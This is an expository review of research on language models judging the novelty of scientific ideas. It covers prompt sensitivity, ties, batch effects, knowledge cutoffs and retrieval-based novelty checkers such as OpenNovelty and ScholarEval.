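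Some changes that look like effects of wording would happen even if the wording stayed the same, so Yorke subtracted the disagreement between unchanged reruns. New criteria that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, only 6.7 percentage points more than reruns alone would have changed.

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested how wording affects judgments of novelty. They used submissions to ICLR 2026 and their public reviews, from which Claude Opus 4.6 extracted passages where a reviewer explicitly called the contribution new or not new. A PhD student checked 50 of these passages without seeing the model's labels and agreed with the model on 47.

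A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted the paper with an average rating in the top tenth of its research area. The less novel papers were those whose originality most reviewers disputed and none praised, and which the conference rejected with average ratings in the bottom tenth. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. As in Liu and Zhai's sample, the two groups differ in overall quality as well as novelty.

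The judges saw only abstracts, with experimental results removed. The human-only set pairs each novel paper with a less novel one from the same area. The human-plus-generated set instead pairs each novel paper with an idea from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received only the name of the research area and a request for a novel idea. Each set has 154 pairs.

Six models judged the pairs: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model saw every pair six times, three times in each order. The idea it chose more often won, and an even split counted as a tie. The verdicts already benefited from repeated runs, order swapping and a comparison item, which a single unaided rating lacks.

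The reference prompt cast the judge as a senior reviewer, defined novelty, and warned against giving credit for haphazard combinations of familiar methods. Sternlicht and colleagues compared it with five alternatives:

- P1 kept the definition but dropped the warnings.
- P2 dropped the definition too.
- P3 told the judge that reviewers for a top AI conference had judged one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one.
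- P4 left out the reviewers and simply asked which idea was novel.
- P5 told the judge that reviewers had found one idea more novel than the other, and asked which.

The table shows how two of the judges decided the 154 pairs of one human idea and one generated idea. The numbers of pairs are converted from the published percentages. Choosing the human idea counts as correct.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4: human / tie / generated | Claude Opus 4.6: human / tie / generated |
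|---|---|---|
| Reference | 120 / 8 / 26 | 133 / 5 / 16 |
| P1 | 105 / 6 / 43 | 124 / 8 / 22 |
| P2 | 123 / 4 / 27 | 127 / 11 / 16 |
| P3 | 144 / 4 / 6 | 154 / 0 / 0 |
| P4 | 63 / 15 / 76 | 112 / 41 / 1 |
| P5 | 92 / 9 / 53 | 121 / 25 / 8 |

GPT-5.4 judged 144 of 154 pairs correctly (93.5%) with P3 and 63 of the same pairs (40.9%) with P4. For accuracy to fall by 52.6 percentage points, at least 81 verdicts had to change, and 86 (55.8%) did. The number can exceed the minimum because some changes, such as a tie becoming a wrong answer, don't affect the number of correct verdicts.

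One objection is that P3 and P4 are different questions. P3 asks the judge to predict what reviewers decided, while P4 asks for its own opinion, and a judge could consistently expect reviewers to favour one idea while preferring the other. Sternlicht and colleagues agree that the prompts aren't equivalent, but argue that a developer could reasonably choose any of them to measure novelty. P5 also weakens the objection, because it mentions reviewers just as P3 does, yet changing "novel" and "not" to "more novel" was enough to reduce GPT-5.4's correct verdicts from 144 to 92.

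The high scores with P3 may not reflect better judgment of novelty either. A judge told that conference reviewers approved of one idea could look for the abstract that most resembles a real submission. In the human-only set, where both ideas came from real submissions, GPT-5.4 did no better with P3 than with the reference prompt.

To reduce differences in style, Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea as a plan with two fields, purpose and mechanism. P3 still helped every judge on the human-plus-generated pairs, so polished academic prose can't be the whole explanation, although the plans may have differed in how specific they were. The drop with P4 became larger, and GPT-5.4 chose the human idea in only 34 of the 154 pairs. On the human-only set, GPT-5.4 lost about 7 points with P4 when the ideas were abstracts and 24 when the same ideas were plans.

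### What ties hide

Switching from the reference prompt to P4 harmed the two judges in different ways. GPT-5.4 often chose the generated idea. Claude Opus 4.6 did so only once, but it tied on 41 pairs, meaning its six answers for each pair split evenly. Its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 72.7% if ties count as failures, but only from 88.0% to 86.0% if they count as half right. A report that gives only one of these results, without the tie rate, could make Claude look either sensitive to the prompt or barely affected by it.

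Ties were more common when one idea in the pair was generated. Averaged over the configurations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied on 18.6% of pairs with two human ideas and 36.6% of pairs with one human and one generated idea. With P2, its tie rate on the mixed pairs reached 57.8%. GPT-5.4's average rose only from 4.2% to 5.4%, but a low tie rate isn't evidence of accuracy, since GPT-5.4's judgments also changed the most.

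### Whether the result depends on assumed labels

Nobody rated most of the generated ideas. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each was less novel than the human idea it was compared with, because the human papers had unanimous support for their originality and the generator was an older model working in a single pass without access to the literature. If some generated ideas were actually more novel, the judges' correct answers would have counted as errors.

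To check the assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing where the ideas came from. Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to get 25 of these pairs right, and those were the most likely to be mislabelled. The professor chose the human idea every time and considered none of the generated ideas novel. This makes widespread mislabelling unlikely, at least for this generator, but it is one person's judgement of 30 pairs.

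These labels affect the accuracy figures but not the finding of instability, because the same 86 verdicts would have changed even if every label were reversed. Chance probably didn't cause most of those changes, since random variation between runs would shift verdicts in both directions rather than reduce choices of the human idea from 144 to 63.

Sternlicht and colleagues also ran a test that needs no labels. They compared ideas from a stronger model with ideas from a weaker one in the same family, as a developer might to check whether a new system is more creative. Changing the prompt altered between a quarter and a third of verdicts on average, although some of those verdicts might have changed even if the same prompt had been run again.

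With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the stronger Claude model won 38.3% of pairs under the reference prompt and 66.9% under P3, a shift of almost 29 points. Ties did not count as wins, so this judge's frequent ties may explain part of the shift. Other judges were much less sensitive to the prompt. The GPT judges' results moved by at most 7.1 points and favoured the stronger system under every prompt.

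A developer could therefore report a large gain in novelty, or none, depending on which prompt they gave the same judge. Checking the judge against human-written papers first might not reveal the problem, since GPT-5.4's scores for those looked fairly steady.

### Whether a fuller rubric cures drift

More detailed instructions, such as a definition of novelty and a list of things to ignore, might keep the scale fixed if vague wording lets it shift. P1 and P2 test this by removing the details.

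When judges assessed one idea at a time in the human-only set, the rubric without warnings gave GPT-5.4 its highest macro-F1 and Claude Opus 4.6 its lowest. Dropping the warnings raised GPT-5.4's macro-F1 from 66.6 to 76.6, but dropping the definition as well lowered it to 61.4. Claude Opus 4.6's macro-F1 fell from 80.5 to 73.9 without the warnings and was 81.2 with no criteria at all.

Warnings did help in one setting. On the human-plus-generated pairs, all six judges became less accurate without them, by 5 to 13 points if ties count as half right. Removing the definition too did less damage for every judge. A possible reason is that the definition gives credit for combining existing approaches or applying them to new problems, which generated ideas often appear to do. Without the warnings, it may encourage a judge to accept such claims too easily. (Supplying related papers, which Sternlicht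 and colleagues also tried, didn't reliably solve the problem.)

Fuller instructions have a clearer effect on the level of scores. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 rate 7,083 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 under ten prompts. When the model was given only the review form, its overall ratings averaged 1.46 points above those of human reviewers on a ten-point scale. Longer instructions, which stressed the conference's selectivity and told the model to choose the lower rating if undecided, reduced the gap to 0.20. But the rank correlation with reviewers rose only from 0.377 to 0.387.

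A still longer prompt included a description of past scoring patterns and an instruction to take about a point off the first rating. The average gap shrank to 0.05 because of that instruction, but the rank correlation fell to 0.321. For contribution, the criterion closest to novelty and importance, the average gap from reviewers' scores also varied with the prompt, by 0.52 points on a four-point scale.

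This partly supports the defenders, because large changes in the level of the scores had little effect on the overall match with human rankings. But the prompts may still have ranked the papers differently. Two rankings that correlate with a third at 0.377 and 0.387 could correlate with each other anywhere from about −0.71 to nearly 1. The actual correlation is probably high, since the same model produced both rankings, but only a direct comparison can show which papers changed rank.

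Detailed descriptions of score levels can also leave a threshold in the wrong place. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the best prompt had the model discuss strengths and weaknesses before scoring several qualities separately. They used this prompt on 150 film plots by people and 150 by language models, and counted a plot as creative if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. The rubric described a 4 for originality as "refreshingly different with clever elements". Only three plots qualified, all by people, so the accuracy in separating human plots from model plots was 51%.

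Yet the human plots had a higher average score, 2.69 against 2.02, so the judge's scores did separate the groups to some extent. The judge failed because it applied a much stricter standard for a 4 than the rubric's wording suggests. On ICLR 2024 papers, its scores did not separate the groups, as accepted papers averaged 2.84 and rejected ones 2.85.

Changing a judge's instructions can make its verdicts more consistent by making it declare more ties. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning and removed several other instructions, the share of outcomes that changed on reruns fell from 21.2% to 5.6%, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

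The order in which a rubric lists its criteria also affects the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), six judges scored stories on six criteria and summaries on four, with the criteria listed in different orders. A criterion's place in the list had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The tests did not cover novelty, but a form that asks about originality, significance and rigour could have the same weakness.

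### The order and company of items in a list

To save money, people often put many items into one prompt and ask for a score for each. The other items then become unintended reference points. An ordinary proposal may look more original after ten dull ones than after ten striking ones, and its position in the list may also affect its score.

*Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which two models ranked randomly ordered responses by how funny or persuasive they were. Position had a strong effect in one setting, where Qwen 72B put the first response it saw in last place 72.5% of the time and Llama 70B did so 38.9% of the time. In some other settings, neither model showed this tendency, so correcting for it would require a separate test of each judge and task.

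*Judged in Company* (2026) measures how the other items in a batch affect a model's judgment of each item. Five small open models judged 2,000 items in random batches of 25. Changing the batches altered 11 to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and short exam answers, 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than rewording the instruction or renaming the items did. Larger models changed 6 to 15% of their decisions. Star ratings for reviews, an easier task, changed by less than 4%.

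When the models judged items in batches, their accuracy against human labels was almost the same as when they judged items one at a time, so a check of overall accuracy would have missed the flips. A majority vote over nine orders of the same batch still left more than half of the flips, because reordering a batch doesn't change which items are in it.

Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, found a similar gap between overall quality and individual decisions in document search. They compared five trained models whose rankings were almost equally good. Each model scored the documents in a list and kept those above a threshold. When the researchers shuffled the lists, the sets of documents that a model kept overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 would mean identical sets. None of the prompt changes they tried made these decisions measurably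 more stable. Training a model to give the same scores regardless of order reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

None of these experiments on lists involved novelty. The contrast between exam answers and star ratings suggests that the effect is greatest where the right answer is unclear, and novelty is often unclear even to experts. *Judged in Company* recommends giving each ambiguous item its own prompt. Storing the shared instructions avoids most of the extra computation, because the model doesn't process them again for every item.

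## What a knowledge cutoff does to judgements of novelty

A model that judges novelty from memory can compare an idea only with work from before its knowledge cutoff, whatever the date of the question. Suppose that someone consults a model in October 2026, after these events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | A paper introduces a method for forecasting floods, which becomes standard over the next decade |
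| 2021 | A little-read paper introduces a method for forecasting landslides |
| January 2026 | The model's training data end |
| April 2026 | A paper introduces a method for forecasting avalanches |

The model can go wrong in four ways:

- The person proposes the avalanche method, unaware of the April paper. The model calls it new, which was true in January but is false in October. The score is too high.
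- The person proposes the landslide method. The training data included the 2021 paper, but the model doesn't recall it, and again the score is too high.
- The person asks how novel the flood paper was in 2016. The model treats the method as routine, because by January 2026 it was, and the score is too low.
- The person asks the same question, and the model gives the flood paper a high score because it recalls that the paper became famous. If it recalled a rejection or a retraction instead, the score would fall.

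Hindsight and fame bias the flood paper's score in opposite directions, so a score that looks right may come from two errors that cancel out.

### Precedents from after the cutoff

A single missing paper can reverse a judgement of novelty. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 95 papers from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, all of which first appeared online after March. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each paper as four new-looking proposals, making 380 copies. The same model, whose training data end in January 2026, then judged the copies using novelty checks from automated research systems. Each check compared a proposal with a pool of up to 20 papers.

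CoI-Agent's novelty check rejected 368 of the 380 copies when the pool contained the original paper, but only 31 when it didn't. Liu and colleagues count the other 349 as correct passes, since the pool no longer contained the original. But a researcher who relied on those passes in October 2026 would have started work that someone had already published. Another check depended much less on the original, rejecting all 380 copies with it and 359 without it. But it rejected almost everything, including 96% of a set of ideas that researchers later pursued.

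A newer model that had learned from these papers might recognize the copies, but it too would not know about papers published after its own cutoff. A literature search can fill that gap only if it finds the right paper.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. They ran it with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and asked for ideas on energy-efficient recommender systems. It labelled all 12 ideas novel, including two that they had supplied. One of these was e-fold cross-validation, a way of testing a model with fewer rounds of computation, proposed so recently that GPT-4o may never have seen it. But the cutoff can't fully explain this, because the system also searched an online database that contained papers using that exact name. The system also labelled micro-batching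 novel, although this technique, in which a model processes its training examples in small groups, is well established and old enough for GPT-4o to have learned it.

### Precedents the model has seen but does not recall

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 AI-generated research proposals and papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 36 of them for the study, and the other 14 were examples that earlier projects had showcased. The experts counted only work available by April 2024, Claude's knowledge cutoff, so later work couldn't count against it. They found 18 documents (36%) that either copied a method step by step or took much of it from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi confirmed 12 of these (24%) with the earlier papers' authors but could not reach the authors for the other six.

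The copying was easy to miss because the wording had changed. One showcased proposal described a "resonance graph" that corresponded to the "weighted adjacency matrix" in a 2023 paper, and its other steps matched too. Expert reviewers in an earlier study had rated the proposal's novelty without noticing. But Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to presume copying, which may have made them too suspicious. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the earlier paper lowered the similarity score by two points or more, and the figures above include those corrections.

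To test recall more directly, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to detect the copying from memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 1.3% of cases. GPT-4o succeeded in 32.7%, probably because it had written the disguises. When the models were also given the original paper, both succeeded in about 89% of cases, which suggests that they usually failed from memory because they didn't recall the original. Some of the 480 papers may have been missing from the training data, so the cutoff may explain part of the failure.

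Newer models seem to do better, but they still miss many precedents. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models whether 40 research questions had already been studied. Each question had been answered in a published paper, but the models were given only other papers on the same topic. GPT-6-Astra correctly said yes to 68% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 55%, compared with 100% and 98% when the answering paper was included. They said yes to only 5% and 15% of altered questions that no known paper answered, so they weren't simply saying yes to everything. The answering papers came from a 2024 benchmark, so they could have been in both models' training data.

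### Old papers in hindsight

In *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Kurt (2024) had ChatGPT 4o-mini score the titles and abstracts of 117,650 journal articles against the REF's criteria. The articles came from the same journals in 2003, 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2023, and the model did not receive the publication dates. In all 26 fields, articles from 2023 scored higher on average than those from 2003. Across these fields, the average rose in 101 of the 104 steps from one sampled year to the next. The trend remained after they allowed for abstract length and the first author's country.

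Publication year had a small effect on the scores of individual articles. It explained 3.6% of the variation on average, from 0.6% in mathematics to 9.4% in business and management.

Thelwall and Kurt had expected newer articles to score higher, because originality depends on when an article was published and the model does not adjust for that. Other explanations are possible. The scores measure overall quality, and the journals may have published better research over time. Authors may also have learned to write abstracts that sound more original. Thelwall and Kurt recommend adjusting scores for field and year, so that a 2003 article is compared only with others from 2003 in its field. This would remove the average penalty for age, but not the extra penalty on a paper that introduced a method later widely adopted.

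An early benchmark rewarded this preference for recent work. In 2024, Lin and colleagues labelled the later of two papers as the more novel. In one prompt, they asked how unique each solution was "given the current research landscape in 2024", even if both papers were years old. With a similar prompt, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on computer science papers rose from 55% for papers two years apart to 79% for papers ten years apart. They conclude that a wider gap makes novelty easier to judge, but a model could get the same result by guessing each paper's age from its vocabulary. In one of their prompts, they also told the model to average the publication dates of similar papers and treat a later average as a sign of novelty.

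Thelwall and Kurt tested the same model and treated its higher scores for recent work as a possible bias, but Lin and colleagues counted its choice of the later paper as correct. The benchmark's label can't be used to tell which reading is right, because it doesn't record what each paper added to the literature of its own year.

Current models may even count a paper as its own precedent. Zyskind gave six models ideas from Schopf and Färber's collection of ICLR 2022 and 2023 submissions and asked whether each had already been studied. The prompts gave the original submission deadline as the date. The models still said yes for 58% of the ideas that reviewers had rated most novel, compared with 28% of those rated least novel, probably because they remembered the submissions themselves. In a separate check without search, they recognised 72% of the top-rated ideas and 33% of the lowest-rated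 ones. Stating a date in the prompt therefore doesn't ensure that a model will ignore what it learned about later years.

A newer model would probably make the hindsight error worse, since its training data contain more of the work that followed an old paper.

### Remembering how a paper was received

If a model recognises the most admired ideas twice as often as the least admired, it could predict reviewers' opinions by giving high marks to the ideas it recognises. Zyskind checked for this by having the six models grade the same ideas from 1 to 5. The measure was AUC, the chance that an idea reviewers rated highly gets a better grade than one they rated poorly, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.68 for ideas the models didn't recognise and 0.67 for those they did, so recognition doesn't seem to have helped. The check can't rule out a weaker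 influence from papers that a model has seen but can't identify.

Kousha and Thelwall cite a test in which several models mostly failed to identify high-profile retracted articles from their titles and abstracts. This is also evidence against simple recall, because these notorious cases should have been among the easiest if models routinely relied on remembering a paper's reputation. Models can't have memorised the REF's deleted article scores either, though they could have learned how often other researchers cited an article.

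Newer models probably remember more existing work. Four open models from an earlier study recognised between 3% and 29% of the ICLR ideas in Zyskind's check, while the six current models recognised 33% of even the lowest-rated ones. This error would therefore become more likely with each release, though there is little sign so far that it drives the scores.

### How a test can control for dates

The simplest precaution is to test a judge on ideas that appeared after its cutoff. Sternlicht and colleagues chose ICLR 2026 submissions because all six of their judges' training data ended before the submission deadline. An early version of a paper might still have been in a judge's training data, but its reviews could not have been, because ICLR released them about two months after the deadline. When judges received related work, the researchers limited the search to papers from before the deadline.

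Zyskind took similar precautions with 40 questions from papers accepted by COLM, a conference on language models. None of the papers had a public version before July 2026. When asked for a yes or no, six models correctly said that between 78% and 100% of the questions were unstudied. But when they answered in their own words, they plainly said this for only 8% to 70% of the questions. Most of the other answers hedged, often by saying that related work had mostly answered the question. A judge can therefore understate as well as overstate the novelty of an idea that appeared after its cutoff.

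Another approach is to generate ideas and see which ones researchers later pursue. Liu and colleagues selected 400 generated ideas that matched none of the earlier papers they checked but had at least one part that appeared in papers after March 2026. A judge that rejects such an idea has probably made a mistake. However, the labels depend on a language model's reading of the papers, and ideas that nobody pursued may have been just as new.

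*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) also compared generated ideas with later papers. The ideas were supposed to anticipate papers from June 2023 to December 2025, but the model that generated them had a cutoff of December 2023. Papers from the first six months could therefore have been in its training data, although Jiang describes this overlap as a safety margin.

The judge's knowledge cutoff may matter even more. Qwen3 32B, the judge, scored 100 ideas generated with the help of earlier literature and tended to give lower novelty scores to those that more closely matched influential later papers (rank correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. But Qwen3 32B came out in April 2025, when many of the matching papers were already in print, so it may have marked those ideas down because they were no longer new.

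Limiting a search to earlier papers doesn't remove the judge's prior knowledge, as Liu and Zhai acknowledge. Their tests also suggest that novelty systems make little use of the dates of the papers they receive. When Liu and Zhai replaced the most recent earlier papers with the same number of papers published after the one being judged, no system reliably gave that paper a lower novelty score, even when some of the later papers cited it.

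Date controls also stop working as newer models are trained on later data. Liu and colleagues would have to rebuild their test with newer papers for any judge whose training data extend past March 2026.

These precautions stop the cutoff from distorting a test, but measuring how much it changes verdicts requires comparing items from before and after it. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) does this for mathematics, using a judge released in 2024 and papers posted from November 2025 to August 2026. The judge did slightly better on these than on older papers, perhaps because the older files were often incomplete. But the experiment tested judgements of how interesting results were, not how novel they were.

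No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the cutoff's effect on novelty verdicts. A clean test would take an idea whose precedent appeared between two cutoff dates and give it to two models that differ only in those cutoffs. Comparing an old release with a new one isn't enough, because the new one is usually more capable. Across 22 models that received the same questions and papers, Zyskind found a correlation of 0.65 between general capability and the accuracy of yes-or-no verdicts.

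## The case for grounding judgements in retrieved literature

Calling a paper novel makes a claim about earlier work, and a model's memory of that work has gaps, so many researchers argue that a judge model should read the relevant papers before giving a verdict. Advocates of retrieval also want the judge to name the papers it used, so that a reader who doubts the verdict can look them up. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes this aim as making novelty verifiable.

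Models without search are unreliable at citing sources. *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Queiroz Da Silva et al., 2025) asked several systems to assess research ideas and checked whether the links they cited led to real papers. Without search, at least 13.9% of Claude 4 Sonnet's references and at least 23.3% of GPT-5.1 Instant's were invalid, compared with between 0 and 1.7% for systems that searched. A paper with a working link may still not support the judge's claim, but readers can check it.

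### One idea, step by step

Suppose an engineer proposes to find leaks in city water pipes by attaching microphones to fire hydrants. A model trained on recordings of leaking gas pipes would flag suspicious sounds, and repair crews would dig at the flagged locations to see how often the model was right. Suppose also that two earlier papers exist. Paper A used a model trained on gas-pipe recordings to find leaks in heating pipes. Paper B put microphones on hydrants to find water leaks, but its system raised an alarm whenever the noise passed a fixed volume.

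The system first breaks the idea into claims. OpenNovelty, for example, extracts a core task and one to three contributions, and words the task in general terms because a newly coined name would match few earlier papers. If the system leaves out the gas-pipe claim at this step, the verdict will be too harsh, because paper B covers most of what remains. If it leaves out the hydrant microphones, it may never find paper B, and the verdict will be too generous.

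Next, the system turns the claims into search queries. Heating engineers may write "acoustic emission monitoring" where the proposal has "listening for leaks", so OpenNovelty words each query in three ways, making 6 to 12 queries per paper. If none of them matches the engineers' vocabulary, the search will miss paper A and the mechanism will look new. Zhang and colleagues warn that authors could exploit this weakness by using vague terms.

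The search then gathers candidate papers. OpenNovelty starts with a wide search because later steps can discard irrelevant papers but can't recover a missed precedent. For one paper about training AI agents, it retrieved 2,328 results and kept 73. The system must also remove copies of the idea and papers published after it, since either could make a new idea look old. Even a wide search can't find papers outside the database, which may lack recent preprints and work in languages other than English.

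Re-ranking decides which candidates the judge will compare closely. A ranking by general topic would favour papers about water leaks and might push paper A off the list. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky et al., 2025) instead ranks papers by purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application. Paper A then ranks higher because it shares the mechanism. If it is still left off the list, the verdict will be the same as if the search had never found it.

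The judge now compares the idea with each remaining paper, claim by claim. It may mistake a shared topic for a shared method and decide that paper B anticipated the gas-pipe model, which makes the verdict too harsh. It may also overlook paper A's method because it treats heating pipes and water pipes as unrelated, and then the verdict is too generous. OpenNovelty reports that an earlier paper refutes a novelty claim only if there are matching quotations from both papers, which software checks against the texts. If the check fails, the finding becomes "cannot refute". This protects authors from false accusations, but some real precedents go unreported.

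Finally, the system combines the comparisons into a verdict and cites the papers behind it. Here, papers A and B each cover part of the idea and together cover most of it. Under Shahid and colleagues' definition the idea is novel, because a new combination of facets is enough. Under a stricter rule that rejected any proposal containing an established claim, it would not be novel. The system could cite the same two papers for either verdict, so even with retrieval it still needs a definition of novelty.

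A numerical score also depends on such a choice. ClaimNov, a system by Liu and colleagues, rates how fully each retrieved paper covers a claim, from 0 to 1. It sorts the ratings from highest to lowest and gives each one half the weight of the one before:

coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

The claim's novelty is 1 minus its coverage. If paper A covers the gas-pipe claim completely (e₁ = 1) and nine other papers don't cover it at all, the coverage is about 0.5, so the novelty is also about 0.5 even though someone has already done the work. ClaimNov doesn't base its verdict on this number alone, because a stronger model reads the matched claims and abstracts before deciding and can give a single precedent more weight.

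Keeping the claims separate also helps a system pass ideas that are only partly new. Liu and colleagues took 100 generated ideas that they assumed to be novel and had a model add one contribution from an earlier paper to each. ClaimNov passed 91 of them, and the best existing check passed 76.

A judge that uses retrieval can still be inconsistent. If two runs word their queries differently, they may compare the same idea with different papers and reach different verdicts. Saving the list of papers and reusing it prevents this, but any relevant paper missing from the list will also be missing from every later run.

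### The Idea Novelty Checker

Before Shahid and colleagues built their Idea Novelty Checker, two of them rated 51 ideas, most AI-generated, as novel, moderately novel or not novel. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.64), partly because they sometimes drew on their own knowledge instead of the supplied papers. In a second round, they used only two categories and judged only from the supplied papers, and kappa rose slightly to 0.68. In four of the eight remaining disagreements, one rater had overlooked a detail in a paper.

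Ideas in different categories could differ only slightly. The raters labelled one idea not novel because it resembled existing frameworks for aligning automated evaluation with human preferences. They labelled another idea with the same purpose novel, although the two ideas shared most of their closest papers. The second idea set out how human and model evaluators would take turns and exchange feedback.

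The checker searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, using keywords and likely titles, and also matches the whole idea against passages of about 500 words. It then compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and keeps the 100 papers closest to the idea. GPT-4o ranks these by facet and keeps ten. It then decides whether the idea is novel, guided by 15 examples that the two raters had labelled.

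Shahid and colleagues tested the checker on 32 ideas and compared it with the novelty checks of AI Researcher and AI Scientist, two systems that generate research ideas. The numbers of correct verdicts below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Novelty check | Correct verdicts out of 32 | Kappa with the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Idea Novelty Checker (GPT-4o) | 26 | 0.59 |
| AI Researcher (GPT-4o) | 25 | 0.52 |
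| AI Researcher (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 18 | 0.19 |
| AI Scientist | 15 | 0.05 |

The paper reports agreement about 13% higher than AI Researcher's (0.59 versus 0.52), but the difference in correct verdicts is one idea. Changing AI Researcher's model changed its number of correct verdicts by seven. AI Scientist may have scored low partly because it reached no conclusion on 18 of the ideas.

Every check received the same ten papers for each idea, so the comparison is between prompts, not searches. The labelled examples probably explain much of the checker's advantage, since GPT-4o with a plain prompt and no examples got 22 right. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that the same people labelled the examples and the test ideas, and that the same system generated many of the ideas in both sets. This overlap may have helped the checker learn the raters' particular view of novelty.

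The raters also judged each idea only against its ten papers, so their labels measure novelty relative to those papers rather than to all earlier work. If the real precedent was missing from the list, they would have labelled the idea novel and counted the same answer from the checker as correct.

In a separate experiment, Shahid and colleagues tested the search and ranking on 58 ideas that counted as not novel, 13 from the test set and 45 from published papers on language processing. The full system identified 52 of them. When they replaced the ranking by facet with a ranking by general relevance, it identified eight. It identified six with embeddings alone, five with unranked results from the passage search, and three with unranked results from the keyword search.

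The drop from 52 to eight is surprisingly large, given that the two rankings shared about eight of their top ten papers on average. The decisive precedent may usually have been among the papers that differed. Counting how often each list contained it would test this explanation. The experiment also tested no novel ideas, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%. It shows that ranking can change verdicts a great deal, but not whether the full system can tell new ideas from old ones.

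### Matching reviewers' assessments of finished papers

Afzal and colleagues built a system to assess finished papers, which make more detailed claims than short ideas do. They based its prompts on habits they noticed in their collection of ICLR 2025 reviewers' remarks, such as checking authors' claims about earlier work instead of accepting them.

The system gathers the papers that a submission cites, searches for relevant ones that it doesn't cite, and keeps the top 20. It extracts each paper's methods, problems, results and claims of novelty from the title, abstract and introduction. It then builds an overview of the field from these details, compares each contribution with the closest earlier work and writes a short assessment.

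Afzal and colleagues report that their system reached 86.5% alignment with reviewers' reasoning and 75.3% agreement with reviewers' conclusions. GPT-4.1 measured alignment by picking out two or three core judgements from each reviewer's assessment and checking whether the system had made similar ones. It measured agreement by classifying the overall verdict on novelty in each assessment as sufficient, insufficient or mixed and checking whether the reviewer's and the system's verdicts matched.

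The figures can differ because two assessments may make the same points but weigh them differently. Suppose a reviewer of the leak-detection project writes that the application to water pipes is new, that the method closely follows paper A, and that the novelty is sufficient. If the system makes both points but finds the novelty insufficient, it matches all of the reviewer's reasoning but not the conclusion.

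Broad assessments also score better on the reasoning measure, because it checks whether the reviewer's points are present and doesn't penalise extra ones. GPT-4.1 rated 52.1% of the system's assessments as deep, meaning they made at least three comparisons with earlier work or very detailed ones. Only 11.5% of human assessments met that standard. This may partly explain why the system matched reviewers more often than a second reviewer did (65.1% for reasoning and 62.8% for conclusions). One reviewer may discuss only the method and another only the application, while the system discusses both.

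The system's conclusion was more favourable than the reviewer's in 16.3% of cases and less favourable in 3.0%. For a second human reviewer, these figures were 6.7% and 15.0%. Someone using the system to screen out unoriginal papers would therefore let through more of them than a second reviewer would.

A system can reach the same conclusion as a reviewer by finding different precedents. A reviewer of a paper on reducing the memory that language models use thought its novelty was limited and cited two earlier methods, H2O and SnapKV. Afzal and colleagues' system also judged the work incremental, but it listed RazorAttention and PyramidKV among the similar methods. Scideator, an earlier system that also checks novelty, compared the paper with RazorAttention too but judged it novel.

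The evaluation has two larger weaknesses. First, the 182 submissions used to develop the prompts were also the test set, so the figures may overstate how well the system works on new papers. Second, GPT-4.1 wrote the system's assessments, rewrote the reviewers' remarks and judged how well the two matched, so GPT-4.1's similar phrasing in both may have raised the scores.

A human evaluation had a more modest result. Three PhD students compared pairs of assessments with a reference written by a reviewer. They preferred the system's assessment to another human's in 36% of comparisons and judged 41% to be ties. Agreement among the students was only fair (kappa 0.29 to 0.37).

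### How later systems vary the design

OpenNovelty compares the full texts of papers and gives no novelty score. For each contribution, it reports whether an earlier paper can refute the claim of novelty, cannot refute it, or leaves the matter unclear. "Cannot refute" means only that the search found no conflicting work. The system can't reliably interpret equations and doesn't analyse figures, so it may misjudge a contribution that depends on either. Zhang and colleagues have published reports on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026 but list measuring agreement with reviewers as future work.

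ScholarEval assesses an idea's contribution and the soundness of its methods. It chooses the dimensions of contribution separately for each idea, so an ecology project might get credit for its data and a computing project for its system design. To assess contribution, it compares only abstracts, which lets it cover more papers. To assess soundness, it reads the methods and results of earlier studies to see whether similar approaches worked.

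Moussa and colleagues tested ScholarEval on 117 ideas from four disciplines, using 1,076 points that reviewers had made about the original papers. A model rated from 1 to 5 how well each assessment covered these points. With Claude 4 Sonnet, ScholarEval averaged 2.77, while the same model alone averaged 2.18 and the best rival research tool 2.33. Even the best score is below the middle of the scale. Because the test measures whether an assessment raises the reviewers' points, a high score wouldn't guarantee a correct verdict on novelty.

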